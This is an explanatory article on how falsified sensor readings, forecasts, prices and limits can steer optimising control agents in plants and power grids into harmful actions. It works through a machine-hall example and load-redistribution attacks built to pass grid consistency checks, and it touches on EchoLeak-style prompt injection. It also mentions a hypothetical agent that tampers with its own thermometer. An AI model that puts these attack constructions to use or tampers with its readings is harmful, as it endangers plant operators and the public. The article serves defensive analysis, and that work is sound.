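# Goal hijacking of optimising AI agents in industrial control

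## What is an optimising agent in a plant, and who can alter what it sees?

Refineries, power grids, waterworks and the cooling plants of large buildings run under automatic control. Most of this control is simple. For example, a device reads a temperature and opens or closes a valve to keep the temperature near a target. An *optimising agent* is software above these devices that repeatedly chooses plant actions to best meet a stated objective, such as the lowest energy bill or the fewest stoppages. It may choose them by solving equations, running a trained policy or using a language model.

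*Goal hijacking* means steering such an agent toward an outcome that an attacker wants. The attacker can do this without changing the agent's goal. Suppose an agent cools a building as cheaply as it can while keeping the supply water below 45°F, and someone makes the thermometer read four degrees too low. Because warmer water costs less, the agent lets the water warm to nearly 49°F. The building overheats, even though the agent is still pursuing its original goal and its calculations are correct.

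### The layers of control

The computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment are called *operational technology* (OT), to distinguish them from office computing. Engineers usually draw them as a stack.

The lowest level of a plant's control system consists of sensors, which measure temperature, pressure, flow or voltage, and actuators, the valves, pumps, motors and breakers that change those quantities. Local controllers, one level up, connect the two. The most common kind runs a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) loop, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) summarises as a reaction to current, accumulated and changing errors. A temperature loop, for example, responds to how far the temperature is from its target, how long it has been off and how fast the gap is changing. Each loop controls a single quantity and may act many times a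 second.

The next layer, supervisory control, gathers readings from the whole site, displays them to operators, raises alarms, stores the history and coordinates the local loops. Above it are the business systems, which handle production plans, purchasing, maintenance schedules and email. In a well-run plant, a guarded boundary separates the business systems from everything below. An optimiser makes that boundary harder to maintain because it needs readings from below and prices, forecasts and plans from above.

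The optimiser normally sits at the supervisory layer or just above it. It sends *setpoints*, which are target values, such as a temperature or pressure, for a simpler local controller to hold, and it seldom moves a valve directly. The local controller limits the agent by accepting only targets within a fixed range, but it carries out a bad target inside that range as promptly as a good one.

A few more terms recur throughout the subject:

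- The *objective* is the quantity that the agent minimises or maximises, such as energy cost or uptime.
- A *constraint* is a limit that the chosen action must respect: water no warmer than 45°F, pressure no higher than the vessel's rating.
- The *state estimate* is the agent's picture of the plant's condition, computed from its readings. The agent works out both the cost of an action and its distance from the limits using this picture, because it has no other.
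- An *interlock* is a fixed rule that blocks an action unless some condition holds. A burner will not light, for example, until a fan has cleared the furnace of gas.
- A *safety instrumented system* is separate equipment with its own sensors that forces the plant to a safe state when a limit is crossed.

Interlocks often read the same sensors as the ordinary controls, so one false reading can cause the optimiser to act wrongly and keep the interlock from tripping. Safety instrumented systems have their own sensors for this reason. But they protect only against the hazards their designers listed, and a lot of expensive damage (worn machines, spoiled product, wasted fuel) can happen well short of their trip points.

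### Three kinds of optimiser

The oldest kind of optimising agent is a mathematical programme. Engineers write equations for how the plant behaves, what each action costs and which limits apply, and a solver finds the cheapest action within those limits. Model predictive control is the most common version in process plants. Rawat defines it as repeatedly solving a control problem over a finite horizon, using an explicit model. The controller carries out the first step of the plan, takes new readings and solves again.

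A trained policy replaces some or all of the equations with a mapping from readings to actions that is learned from data. The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which software adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. The attraction is that nobody has to build and maintain a physics model of each building or furnace, which matters most at older sites where no such model exists.

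The newest kind is a language-model agent. It receives readings, logs, manuals and messages as text, reasons in text, and acts by calling software tools, one of which may write a setpoint. Unlike a solver, it can read a maintenance note or an operator's email, but it does not sharply separate information about the plant from instructions to itself. An attacker can therefore place instructions in the text it reads, which would not work against a mathematical programme or a trained policy.

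### The Google and Trane experiments

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives an unusually full public account of a trained agent controlling real equipment. DeepMind and Google worked with Trane, a provider of building management systems, at two sites: a university chiller plant that cooled several buildings, and a commercial building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. A chiller plant makes cold water for air conditioning and releases the heat outdoors. Running its cooling towers harder takes more electricity but lets the chillers use less.

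Every five minutes the agent, called BCOOLER, received 50 of the 176 available measurements. It returned up to 12 values: temperature setpoints for chillers and towers, a water flow, a pressure, and how many chillers, towers and pumps should run. Its reward was the negative of the energy the plant used in those five minutes.

BCOOLER has no network that maps readings straight to actions. Ten neural networks, trained on the plant's own records, predict what a candidate action would do over the next 15 minutes, both to energy use and to each of 24 measurements that must stay within limits. At each step the software generates around 100,000 candidates that already satisfy 59 limits on the actions themselves. For a measurement with an upper limit $u$, it then keeps only those candidates for which

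$$\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u,$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the ten predictions, $\sigma$ is their spread and $\alpha$ is a caution factor, set to 1. The more the networks disagree, the further from the limit a candidate has to stay. Among the survivors BCOOLER takes the one with the lowest predicted energy use, again with a penalty for disagreement. In 5% of steps it tries a promising but less certain action, so as to learn from the result. Domain experts' rules, and not the networks, settled how many chillers to run, since that choice had to hold for two hours.

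BCOOLER is guaranteed to keep its actions within their limits, but according to Luo and colleagues, it keeps measurements within theirs only if its prediction model is correct. The measurements fed into the model must also be correct.

A rule-based controller ran the plant by default, and BCOOLER's recommendations took effect only after an operator flipped a switch. The building management system ran its own safety checks on each action and could modify it before it reached the equipment. Control reverted automatically if BCOOLER broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or produced no action, and both Google's team and Trane could turn BCOOLER off by hand. Because the automatic reversion for a broken constraint depends on measured values, it is a good defence against the agent's mistakes but a much weaker one against a false measurement, which can hide the violation.

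Each test lasted three months. The agent and the rule-based controller ran on alternate days. The analysis excluded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and building load. BCOOLER saved about 9% of energy at one site and 13% at the other. Luo and colleagues think the gain over an average plant would be larger, because engineers had tuned the rule-based controllers before the comparison. But BCOOLER saved less in hot weather with heavy loads, when the machines were near capacity. Both tests ran in the season between warm and cool weather, so the savings might have been smaller over a full summer.

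A master thermometer on the shared supply pipe determined whether the water met its 45°F limit, but each chiller was controlled by its own thermometer. At times the chiller's thermometer read 2°F higher than the master, so a chiller set to 45°F delivered water that the master measured at 43°F. BCOOLER learned to request 47°F, which brought the master reading to exactly 45°F. Luo and colleagues list this among the agent's improvements, which is correct if the master thermometer was accurate. If the master had instead been reading 2°F low, the same learning would have taken the water two degrees past its limit without any attacker being involved, and nothing in the records would have looked wrong.

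### How much authority agents have in 2026

Closed-loop authority is the power to change setpoints without a person approving each change. An agent's level of authority depends more on what kind of agent it is than on the year.

Mathematical optimisers have controlled industrial equipment for decades. Model predictive controllers adjust refinery units around the clock, and grid operators' dispatch programmes reset generator output every few minutes. Trained policies control equipment in a few areas. The best documented is cooling, where errors develop slowly and most do little harm. In 2022 Luo and colleagues observed that most reinforcement-learning work on heating and cooling had only run in simulation. The notable exceptions they listed were a single office room, one floor of an office building, the hot-water tanks and heat pumps of 20 houses, and Google's own data centres. Rawat's March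 2026 survey, which covers many fields besides building control, describes the evidence on real-world deployments as narrower than the rest of the evidence, and the methods as brittle and reliant on accurate simulators.

Language-model agents probably have the least direct control. So far they mainly summarise alarms, draft work orders and propose settings that an operator accepts or rejects. Joint government guidance from 2025 tends to favour keeping people in charge. This ranking is a judgement, because nobody appears to keep a public count and a company that had given a model direct control would have little reason to advertise it.

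Limiting the agent to an advisory role is also weaker protection than it sounds, because the operator who approves a recommendation usually sees the same readings the agent used.

### Which inputs an outsider could alter

An optimiser draws on more sources than the controllers beneath it, and they differ a good deal in how hard they are to reach.

| Input | What the agent uses it for | Access an outsider would need, in general terms |
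|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings | The state estimate | A presence inside the control network, or physical reach to the instrument |
| Forecasts of weather, demand or load | What the plant will face in the coming hours | Influence over the outside supplier or the link to it |
| Prices | What each action costs | Influence over the price feed, or enough market weight to move the price itself |
| Maintenance records | Which machines are available and how well they run | An ordinary account on a business system, such as a contractor's |
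| Documents, tickets and messages | Context for a language-model agent | Sometimes only the ability to send or file a document |
| Training data | What a learned model predicts | Access to the stored history, or influence over readings that later enter it |

The inputs that affect the plant most directly are generally the hardest to reach. Falsifying a pressure reading requires access that many plants spend heavily to deny to outsiders. Forecasts and maintenance notes pass through less protected systems, but their effect is indirect, since they change which action looks cheapest without changing the measured condition of the plant. Who can alter the inputs also depends on where the agent runs. BCOOLER was an external agent that exchanged data with the building's management system, and Luo and colleagues expect such cloud-connected management systems to become more common. When the agent runs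 off site, readings travel out and setpoints travel back, so whoever runs the connection could also alter either.

An attacker who corrupts an agent's training data does damage that continues after the attacker loses access. BCOOLER retrained every day on all the data collected up to that day. In a system built that way, false readings mislead the agent when they arrive and continue to affect its predictions even after someone repairs the sensor.

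Plants produce plenty of false data without an attacker. In the two buildings, the engineers found missing values, physically impossible values, sudden jumps, sensors stuck on one number, and thermometers that drifted until someone recalibrated them. Automatic checks caught many of these problems, but the engineers found others only by closely monitoring BCOOLER's performance, or after the system had removed BCOOLER from control. Many of these accidental faults looked odd, whereas an attacker can choose values that look normal.

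### Two senses of "goal hijacking"

People use "goal hijacking" for two attacks that call for different defences. In one, the attacker replaces the agent's goal. For example, the operator asks for low energy use, but the agent reads a planted instruction and pursues something else instead. In the other, the attacker leaves the goal alone and falsifies the evidence, so the agent keeps saving energy while misjudging the plant's condition. Checking whether the agent still follows its assigned goal will expose the first attack but not the second.

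The best-known definition of goal hijacking is mainly about replaced goals. OWASP, a non-profit foundation whose lists of software risks many security teams use, released a list for AI agents in December (OWASP, 2025). Its first entry is "Agent Goal Hijack" (ASI01). *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), which announced the list, illustrates this entry with EchoLeak, an attack in which hidden text in an email made Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out private data. The announcement also mentions false signals, but under ASI08, which covers failures that cascade from one automated system to the next.

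*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a slide presentation by the project's co-lead, has the same emphasis. A summary in the slides, still marked as a release candidate, describes ASI01 as manipulation of an agent's natural-language input to alter its intended goals, and explains that "agents interpret text as intent". A false pressure reading is not natural language and carries no intent, so this wording does not cover it.

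Two other entries in the slides come closer. ASI06 concerns poisoned memory and context, where an agent treats planted information as true in later tasks. The example for ASI08 is closer still. A detection agent mistakes harmless network traffic for an attack, and the defence agents downstream isolate networks and shut down services. They still have the goal of defending the network, but they act on a false alert, whether the detection agent made an error or someone injected the alert.

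A broader version of ASI01 appears in *OWASP / Agentic Top 10*, a restatement of the list by LatticeFlow AI, a company that evaluates AI systems against such frameworks. It adds "decision pathways" to the things an attacker may manipulate, and it includes deceptive tool outputs and poisoned external data among the means. A falsified reading that reaches a language-model agent through a software tool would fit that description. However, the broader wording is LatticeFlow AI's own, and the four controls it attaches to the entry mainly address replaced goals: distrusting natural-language inputs, locking the agent's standing instructions, confirming intent before any goal-changing or high-impact action, and watching for drift from normal behaviour. Together, these controls would protect the agent's instructions well but do almost nothing to establish whether a sensor reading was accurate. The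 confirmation step and the watch for drift might still catch an agent acting on false readings, if the resulting action looked unusual enough.

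## How can a false input make a harmful action score best?

An optimising agent ranks actions by the effects it calculates from its data, so anyone who changes the data can change the ranking. In symbols, the agent picks the action $a$ that solves

$$\min_a\; J(a,\hat{x}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad g(a,\hat{x}) \le 0.$$

Here $J$ is the objective, which the agent tries to minimise, and $g$ represents the limits, with a value above zero meaning that the action breaks one. $\hat{x}$ is the estimate of the plant's state that the agent uses in its calculation, and $x$ is the true state. Skogestad (2004) describes optimal plant operation in much the same form, as minimising a single cost subject to equations and inequalities.

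The plant responds to the action according to $x$, which does not appear in the agent's problem. A harmful action can therefore score best if it satisfies the constraint for the false input, $g(a,\hat{x}) \le 0$, but violates it in the plant, where $g(a,x) > 0$. The attacker looks for false data that make the agent choose the attacker's preferred action as its best option. *Online Poisoning Attacks Against Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2022) defines the attack in this way for one family of controllers, as a search for a bounded change to the data that makes the controller's optimal plan serve an objective the attacker has chosen.

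### Four places where false data can enter

A false input acts most directly through the state estimate, since a shifted reading shifts the estimate. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (2012) works out how far a constant false offset can push a plant's condition without setting off an anomaly detector. The largest undetected push is proportional to the disturbance the detector tolerates, so halving the tolerance halves the push. But no usable detector has zero tolerance, because sensors are noisy even without tampering.

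Some of the limits an optimiser must respect are also input data. A power line can safely carry more current on a cold, windy day than on a hot, still one, so some grids update the limit as conditions change. *A Taxonomy of Data Attacks in Power Systems* (2020) describes an attack that falsifies these limits. The grid operator's software then finds the cheapest way to meet demand within the false limits. This can overload lines until they trip, which adds to the risk of a wider failure.

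Prices and similar figures enter through the objective, where they set how the agent weighs one action against another. Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024), in *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents to charge and discharge a building's battery in simulation. The environment supplies 31 inputs, among them the electricity price, forecasts of that price up to 24 hours ahead, and the carbon intensity of the supply. A false price can leave the agent's picture of the battery correct and still make charging look cheap at the wrong hour. (For an agent that is still learning, a corrupted reward can do similar damage.)

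The agent also needs a model of what its actions will do. Some controllers have no equations for this and instead combine recordings of the plant's past behaviour with its latest measurements to make predictions. *Online Poisoning Attacks Against Data-Driven Predictive Control* focuses on the latest measurements because they arrive in real time and are probably checked less than the recordings.

An agent's model includes any forecast it uses to predict the result of an action. *Adversarial Examples for Model-Based Control* (Li, Topcu and Chinchali, 2022) studies a battery whose future charge depends on both its operator's actions and customers' demand. The controller has exact information about the current charge but gets the demand forecast from outside, and a false forecast is enough to spoil its plan.

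A single false reading can distort the agent's state estimate. If the agent keeps adjusting its model to fit its measurements, the same reading can then distort the model too.

### A hall that overheats while the log shows 27 °C

Suppose a machine hall would sit at 35 °C with no cooling, and each kilowatt of cooling power $u$ lowers its temperature by 0.1 °C:

$$T = 35 - 0.1u.$$

The hall must stay at or below 27 °C, and the agent's objective is to use as little power as possible. The limit requires $35 - 0.1u \le 27$, so $u$ must be at least 80. The agent chooses 80 kW, and the hall settles at 27 °C.

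Now someone makes the thermometer read 3 °C low. At 80 kW the hall is still at 27 °C, as the agent's formula predicted, but the reading is 24 °C. The agent treats the gap as a sign that the hall is producing less heat than the formula assumes, and changes the 35 to 32. The constraint becomes $32 - 0.1u \le 27$, and the lowest power that satisfies it is 50 kW. At 50 kW the thermometer reads 27 °C, as the revised formula predicts, but the true temperature is $35 - 5 = 30$ °C. The log therefore records a hall at its limit, no prediction error and a power saving of $30/80 = 37.5\%$.

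The agent needs the correction step because heat loads do change. If new machines raised the 35 to 38, an agent that never corrected its formula would stay at 80 kW and let the hall reach 30 °C, even with every sensor working properly. Without the step, the agent under attack would have stayed at 80 kW and the hall at 27 °C, with an unexplained gap of three degrees in the log. But if the heat load really had fallen by three degrees, the agent would have received the same readings as in the attack and could not have distinguished the two cases from its data. With a real fall, 50 kW would have been the right choice and the saving would have been genuine.

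Many controllers correct their models gradually to avoid reacting to noise. The table shows the same hall when the agent removes half of the gap at each step.

| Step | Heat term in the formula | Power chosen | True temperature | Reading | Gap between prediction and reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer first reads low | 35 | 80 kW | 27 °C | 24 °C | 3 °C |
| One correction | 33.5 | 65 kW | 28.5 °C | 25.5 °C | 1.5 °C |
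| Two corrections | 32.75 | 57.5 kW | 29.25 °C | 26.25 °C | 0.75 °C |
| Settled | 32 | 50 kW | 30 °C | 27 °C | 0 °C |

The gap is widest while the hall is still safe and shrinks as the hall heats up, so anyone who checked the model's accuracy after the hall had settled would find nothing wrong.

Falsifying other inputs in the same hall gives different results. If someone changes the stored limit from 27 to 30 °C, the agent again chooses 50 kW and the hall again reaches 30 °C, but the thermometer accurately reads 30 °C and anyone who remembers the real limit can see the problem. If someone changes the stored effect of a kilowatt from 0.1 to 0.16 °C, the agent first chooses 50 kW, because $35 - 0.16 \times 50 = 27$. The thermometer then reads 30 °C, and the agent returns to 80 kW as it corrects its formula. A false price has no effect here, because at any price above zero the cheapest permitted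 choice is still 80 kW. A false price would matter if the agent could choose when to cool.

So in this hall a true reading repairs a false model, whereas a false reading corrupts a true one.

### Errors at a limit and errors away from one

The hall overheats by three degrees because the thermometer is wrong by three degrees. An error of one degree would have put it at 28 °C, and an error of six at 33 °C. This proportionality is general. A *binding constraint* is a limit that the chosen action reaches exactly, so that $g(a,\hat{x}) = 0$. For a small error in the estimate, the true position relative to that limit is

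$$g(a,x) \approx \frac{\partial g}{\partial x}\,(x - \hat{x}),$$

which means that the violation grows in proportion to the error. The direction matters as well. A thermometer that read three degrees high would have made the agent use 110 kW and hold the hall at 24 °C, which wastes power and harms nothing. Accidental errors go both ways, but an attacker can always choose the harmful direction.

Away from any limit, the agent settles where the cost curve is flat, with a little more or a little less of the action costing almost the same. Write $a^*(x)$ for the best action when the truth is $x$. The agent takes $a^*(\hat{x})$ instead, and for a single action the extra cost is

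$$J(a^*(\hat{x}),x) - J(a^*(x),x) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial a^2}\left(\frac{d a^*}{d x}\right)^{2}(\hat{x}-x)^2.$$

The slope of the cost function is zero at the best action, so the loss has no linear term in the error and grows with its square. Small errors therefore cause very little loss.

A cooling tower shows the size of the difference. Suppose the plant draws 100 kW at the best fan speed and $0.02d^2$ kW more when the speed is $d$ percentage points off. Suppose also that the best speed rises by two points for each degree the outdoor temperature rises. An outdoor thermometer that is wrong by 3 °C then puts the fan six points off and wastes 0.72 kW, less than 1%. A 6 °C error wastes four times as much, still under 3 kW. By contrast, a 3 °C error in the hall's thermometer took the hall 3 °C past a limit that might be there to protect the machines.

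Li and colleagues derived the squared law for a standard type of controller and then measured both effects on one simulated task. Their controller planned a battery's charging over 120 hours, using real hourly electricity demand from part of the eastern United States in 2015. They changed the demand forecast by a total amount $\delta$ and measured how this affected the cost and the battery's total activity, the sum of all charging and discharging.

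| Size of the change to the forecast, $\delta$ | Increase in cost, when the attack aims at cost | Increase in total activity, when the attack aims at activity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 1.2% |
| 7 | 1,000% | 4.3% |
| 20 | 8,500% | 12% |

From the first row to the last, the change to the forecast and the activity each grow tenfold, while the cost grows a hundredfold. The activity matters because an energy limit would apply to it. The attacks aimed at activity did not necessarily raise the cost, so an operator who watched only the cost might have missed them.

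The cost column also shows that a loss that grows with the square of the error can still be large. The loss is small when the error is small *and* its square is multiplied by a modest number. In this task the multiplier is large, probably because the calculation fixes the whole 120-hour plan from one forecast, so errors accumulate in the battery's charge. A controller that measured the charge and replanned every hour would likely lose much less. Neither law covers a choice between separate options, such as running two chillers or three, where a tiny error can change the decision and a larger one may have no effect.

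An agent's exposure therefore depends on how often it operates at a limit, which in process plants is most of the time. Skogestad's *Work on self-optimizing control* observes that most of the variables a plant controls are usually at a limit, such as the maximum permitted impurity in a product, and that any distance from these limits, which engineers call back-off, costs money. Bottari, Marchetti and Marchetti's *Self-Optimizing Steady-State Back-Off Approach for Control Structure Selection* treats the resulting loss as a quantity to minimise. Google's cooling agent removed its back-off when it learned to use the two spare degrees in its supply water.

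Linear programmes, in which the cost and the limits are all straight-line functions, are the extreme case, because a solver normally finds their best solution at a corner where several limits bind at once. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, examined 90 such problems from a standard test collection. In 13 of them, changing the imprecisely known coefficients by 0.01% could make the optimal solution break some limit by more than half of that limit's value. The violation is still proportional to the error, but the multiplier is in the thousands.

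Power grids provide evidence that false data do not always cause physical harm. Grid operators commonly schedule generators so that the loss of any one line or generator leaves everything else within its limits, a rule called N-1. As a result, many lines normally carry less than they could. *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks* (2020) concludes that the rule makes physical damage hard to bring about, even for a very well-informed attacker. If false data make a full line look less than full, the scheduling software sends more power through it until it looks full again, just as the agent in the hall used up its three imaginary degrees. But the line started with spare capacity, so the real flow may still be tolerable.

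The optimiser must keep this spare capacity because $g$ includes it as a limit. If a margin exists only because an operator has always run the hall a little cool, the optimiser will remove it to make savings. When the data are accurate, this is what the owner bought the optimiser to do.

### A good objective does not correct a false belief

When an optimising system does something harmful, people usually suspect a badly chosen objective. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Suppose the hall's operator asks the agent to use as little power as possible while keeping the temperature below 27 °C, but forgets to mention humidity. The agent might then let the air become damp enough to corrode the machines. Its readings would all be true, and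 the fault would lie in the objective.

An agent might also falsify its own readings. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses agents that corrupt the information used to calculate their reward. According to the paper, an agent has an instrumental goal to do this, meaning a goal it pursues as a means to reward, if it can and if doing so raises the observed reward. In the hall, an agent that controlled the air vents might discover that blowing cold air onto the thermometer takes less power than cooling the room.

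In each of these cases, as in the attack, the log can show 27 °C and a low power bill. The repairs have little in common:

| | Objective | Readings | Source of the fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Leaves out something the operator wants | True | The designer's omission | Rewrite the objective |
| Tampering by the agent | May be sound | False | The agent's own action | Remove the agent's means or its incentive |
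| Goal hijacking by false data | May be sound | False | An outsider | Check the readings against something the outsider does not control |

Everitt and colleagues propose agent designs that remove the incentive to tamper. These designs would not have helped in the hall, because the false reading did not depend on the agent's incentives.

A more safety-conscious objective would not help either. An engineer who worries about overheating might add a heavy penalty to the power bill for every degree above 27 °C. The agent calculates that penalty from its estimate of the temperature, which never goes above 27 °C, so the penalty stays at zero and the agent still chooses 50 kW. The penalty would help only if it made the agent stop well short of the limit, in which case the margin would provide the protection.

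Replying to a reader of *Specification gaming*, DeepMind's researchers explained that even a reward function that captured the task perfectly would still depend on correct assumptions about the environment. Koelemij (2026), in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, applies the same reasoning to hazardous plants. He writes that an autonomous system with a manipulated picture of the process may still make "internally logical decisions", but that these may no longer be safe for the physical process. Koelemij, a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, argues from experience and reports no experiment, but the algebra is enough to support him on this point.

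### Could the attacker simply attack the plant?

Someone who can falsify a plant's sensors may be able to damage the plant directly, in which case the agent adds nothing to the danger. *Grid Trouble in Paradise* (2026), for example, considers attackers who need no agent to deceive, because they take over many small energy devices connected to a power grid and command their output themselves. It calculates the worst voltages and line overloads that these attackers could physically cause.

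The hall example strengthens the objection, because a plain thermostat set to 27 °C, with no optimiser above it, would also cut the cooling until the false reading reached 27 °C. The hall would still end up at 30 °C, so by this comparison the agent has not made the outcome worse.

But few operators would set a thermostat exactly at the limit. One who knew that thermometers drift might choose 24 °C, and the same false reading would then have left the hall at 27 °C, just inside the limit. The agent amplified the attack by removing that three-degree margin beforehand. An optimiser can also amplify an attack by extending its reach. A thermostat turns one reading into one action, while an agent like Google's sets many machines from the same pool of readings, so a person who can alter a single input may be able to affect equipment to which they have no access.

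An attacker may also need less access when a plant uses an optimising agent. Broda-Milian and colleagues argue that altering an agent's observations takes less access than compromising the controller that runs it. *Online Poisoning Attacks Against Data-Driven Predictive Control* points out that encryption does not protect a sensor from changes to its physical surroundings, so a thermometer in a cold draught will send a false temperature over a secure link. Forecasts are the strongest example. In the battery task of Li and colleagues, the false forecasts come from an outside supplier who has no other way to influence the battery. A thermostat does not respond to demand forecasts, so in a plant without an optimiser, a false forecast can affect the equipment only if a person acts on it.

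An attack that needs less access can still need a lot of it, and the attacks in the literature often assume a lot of knowledge too. The attack on line ratings in *A Taxonomy of Data Attacks in Power Systems* requires the ability to change the ratings, plus prior knowledge of the network's layout, the power flowing in and out at each point, the generators' capacities and costs, and the lines' limits. Someone who has gathered all that may well have found a more direct way to attack. Deceiving the software is also less reliable than giving commands directly. The attacker in *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult* cannot predict exactly how the grid's software will respond to the false data, so the new schedule may not do what the attacker intended.

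Other attacks need less information. Li and colleagues show that the forecast change that raises cost the most depends only on the battery's dynamics and the controller's cost function, so the attacker can work it out without knowing the actual demand or the battery's charge. Broda-Milian and colleagues also tested an attacker without access to the agent's internals, who learns to imitate the agent from its past inputs and actions. This attack worked, but it needed larger and therefore more noticeable changes to the inputs.

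The objection therefore holds only for attackers who can already command the equipment, not for those limited to altering data. Nobody seems to have measured how many real attackers are limited in this way, but they probably become more common as agents draw on more outside feeds.

Even an attacker who could act directly might prefer to hijack the agent, because that conceals the attack. Shutting off the hall's cooling directly leaves a record of a strange command. In the hijacked hall, the command came from the authorised agent, stayed within its permitted range and appeared in the log as a saving. Koelemij worries about a slower version, in which small changes, each plausible by itself, use up a plant's margin without causing a trip or a visible disruption. Broda-Milian and colleagues also suggest that false observations could hide the cause of an attack. They tested whether statistics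 could pick out the altered inputs, not whether an investigator would trace the damage back to them. In the hall, anyone who checked with a second thermometer would discover the overheating at once, but might well start by blaming the agent.

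## What happens when the optimiser is a mathematical programme?

Among mathematical optimisers, researchers have studied the effects of false data longest in the software that schedules power stations. *A Taxonomy of Data Attacks in Power Systems* follows this research from 2009 and describes nineteen kinds of attack on grid control. *Load redistribution* is the kind most like the attack on the machine hall. An attacker makes some of the demand for electricity appear to the control room to be in a different place, and the software schedules the power stations for that false pattern. This can overload a line that appears to have spare capacity.

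### From readings to a schedule

A grid's control room runs three calculations in a loop, each using the results of the one before.

*State estimation* turns readings of power flow and voltage into one consistent picture of the grid. The readings are noisy, and there are more of them than the calculation needs, so the software looks for the set of voltages that fits them best. It then compares each reading with the fitted value, discards the worst one if the mismatch is too large, and repeats until the rest agree. It uses this picture and the known output of the generators to work out the demand at each *bus*, a junction where lines, generators and customers connect.

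*Contingency analysis* checks whether the grid meets the N-1 rule. The software removes one line or transformer at a time, recalculates every flow, and lists the equipment that would then be near or over its limit. Each item on the list becomes an extra limit for the next calculation.

*Economic dispatch* chooses how much each generator should produce. This is the optimising agent, and it depends on the other two calculations for its information. Kaviani and Hedman (2020), in *An Enhanced Energy Management System Including a Real-Time Load-Redistribution Threat Analysis Tool*, set out a basic version, which in slightly simplified notation is

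$$\min_{P}\ \sum_g c_g P_g \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_g P_g = \sum_i L_i,\qquad |F_k| \le F_k^{\max},\qquad P_g^{\min}\le P_g \le P_g^{\max}.$$

$P_g$ is the output of generator $g$ and $c_g$ is its cost per megawatt-hour. $L_i$ is the estimated demand at bus $i$, and $F_k$ is the flow on line $k$, which the software calculates from the generation and estimated demand at every bus. Control rooms add the limits from contingency analysis, limits on how fast generators can change their output, and a requirement to keep some generation in reserve.

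The demands $L_i$ appear twice, in the total that generation must match and in every line flow. An attacker who changed the total would risk detection, because the operator is in direct contact with the large power stations and knows what they are producing. A load redistribution attack therefore adds demand at some buses and subtracts the same amount at others. Kaviani and Hedman also cap each change at a fixed fraction of the forecast demand, because a town that suddenly appeared to use twice its normal power would attract attention. False readings built this way can agree with one another well enough to pass the consistency check in state estimation. In *Comprehensive Survey and Taxonomies of False Injection Attacks in Smart Grid*, Reda, Anwar and Mahmood (2021) trace this result to the original 2009 work.

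### Two places and one line

Suppose customers at A need 100 MW and customers at B need 150 MW. Power costs \$20 per megawatt-hour to generate at A and \$50 at B, and the line from A to B can carry at most 100 MW. The cheapest schedule fills the line. A generates 200 MW, half of it for B, and B generates the remaining 50 MW, at a total cost of \$6,500 an hour.

Now someone falsifies the readings so that 20 MW of B's demand appears to be at A. The total is still 250 MW. The software calculates that A needs 120 MW and can still send 100 MW down the line, so it sets A to 220 MW and B to 30 MW. But customers at A really use only 100 MW, and the other 120 MW flows to B over a line rated for 100 MW.

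| | Demand reported at A and B | Generation at A and B | Cost per hour | Flow on the screen | True flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True readings | 100 and 150 MW | 200 and 50 MW | \$6,500 | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| 20 MW of B's demand reported at A | 120 and 130 MW | 220 and 30 MW | \$5,900 | 100 MW | 120 MW |
| 20 MW of A's demand reported at B | 80 and 170 MW | 180 and 70 MW | \$7,100 | 100 MW | 80 MW |

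The saving of \$600 an hour in the middle row is real, because the generators produce 220 and 30 MW and the fuel costs \$5,900. An auditor who checked the bills would find them correct, and would have to measure the line itself to find the overload.

In the bottom row, the falsehood is reversed. The line looks full when it has 20 MW to spare, so the operator pays an extra \$600 an hour for generation that B doesn't need. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) describes the same two outcomes for other falsified grid data. Understating a line's capacity makes the line look congested and brings in more expensive generators, while understating the power already on a line can lead the software to overload it.

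Neither attack would work if the line could carry 200 MW, because A would then supply all 250 MW wherever the 20 MW of demand was reported. The false data alter the schedule only because the line's limit is a binding constraint.

### The attacker's problem contains the operator's

With two places, it is easy to see how the operator's software will respond. On a real grid the attacker has to calculate the response, which leads to one optimisation problem inside another:

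$$\max_{\delta}\ f\big(P^*(\delta),\, d\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i \delta_i = 0,\qquad |\delta_i|\le \alpha\, d_i,$$

where $P^*(\delta)$ is the cheapest schedule that satisfies every limit when demand appears to be $d+\delta$. Here $d$ is the true demand at each bus, $\delta$ is the false change, $\alpha$ is the largest fraction by which any reported demand may differ from the truth, and $f$ is the true flow on the line that the attacker wants to overload. The operator's software minimises cost using $d+\delta$, but the flow $f$ depends on $d$. In the example, a cap of $\alpha = 20\%$ allows A's reported demand to rise by 20 MW at most, so the middle row of the table is already the worst the attacker can do. With a cap of 10%, the true flow would reach only 110 MW.

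The same structure can describe an attacker who wants to cost the operator money, if the cost of the schedule replaces the flow. *Synthesizing Grid Data with Cyber Resilience and Privacy Guarantees* (2025) uses this version to study a risk of releasing grid data. An attacker seldom knows the true demands $d$, but could estimate them from the artificial data sets that grid companies might release for research, even if the companies have added noise to protect privacy.

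An attacker can solve this problem correctly and still fail. Verma, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Impact of Solar Integration on Grid Security* that a dispatch problem may have several equally good solutions, some of which cause no overload, and that the attacker cannot control which one the operator uses. The attacker's calculation also depends on how accurately they have modelled the operator's software. Much of the early work assumed that the operator solves a simple dispatch problem like the one above, with no contingency limits.

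### Chu and colleagues' simulated control room

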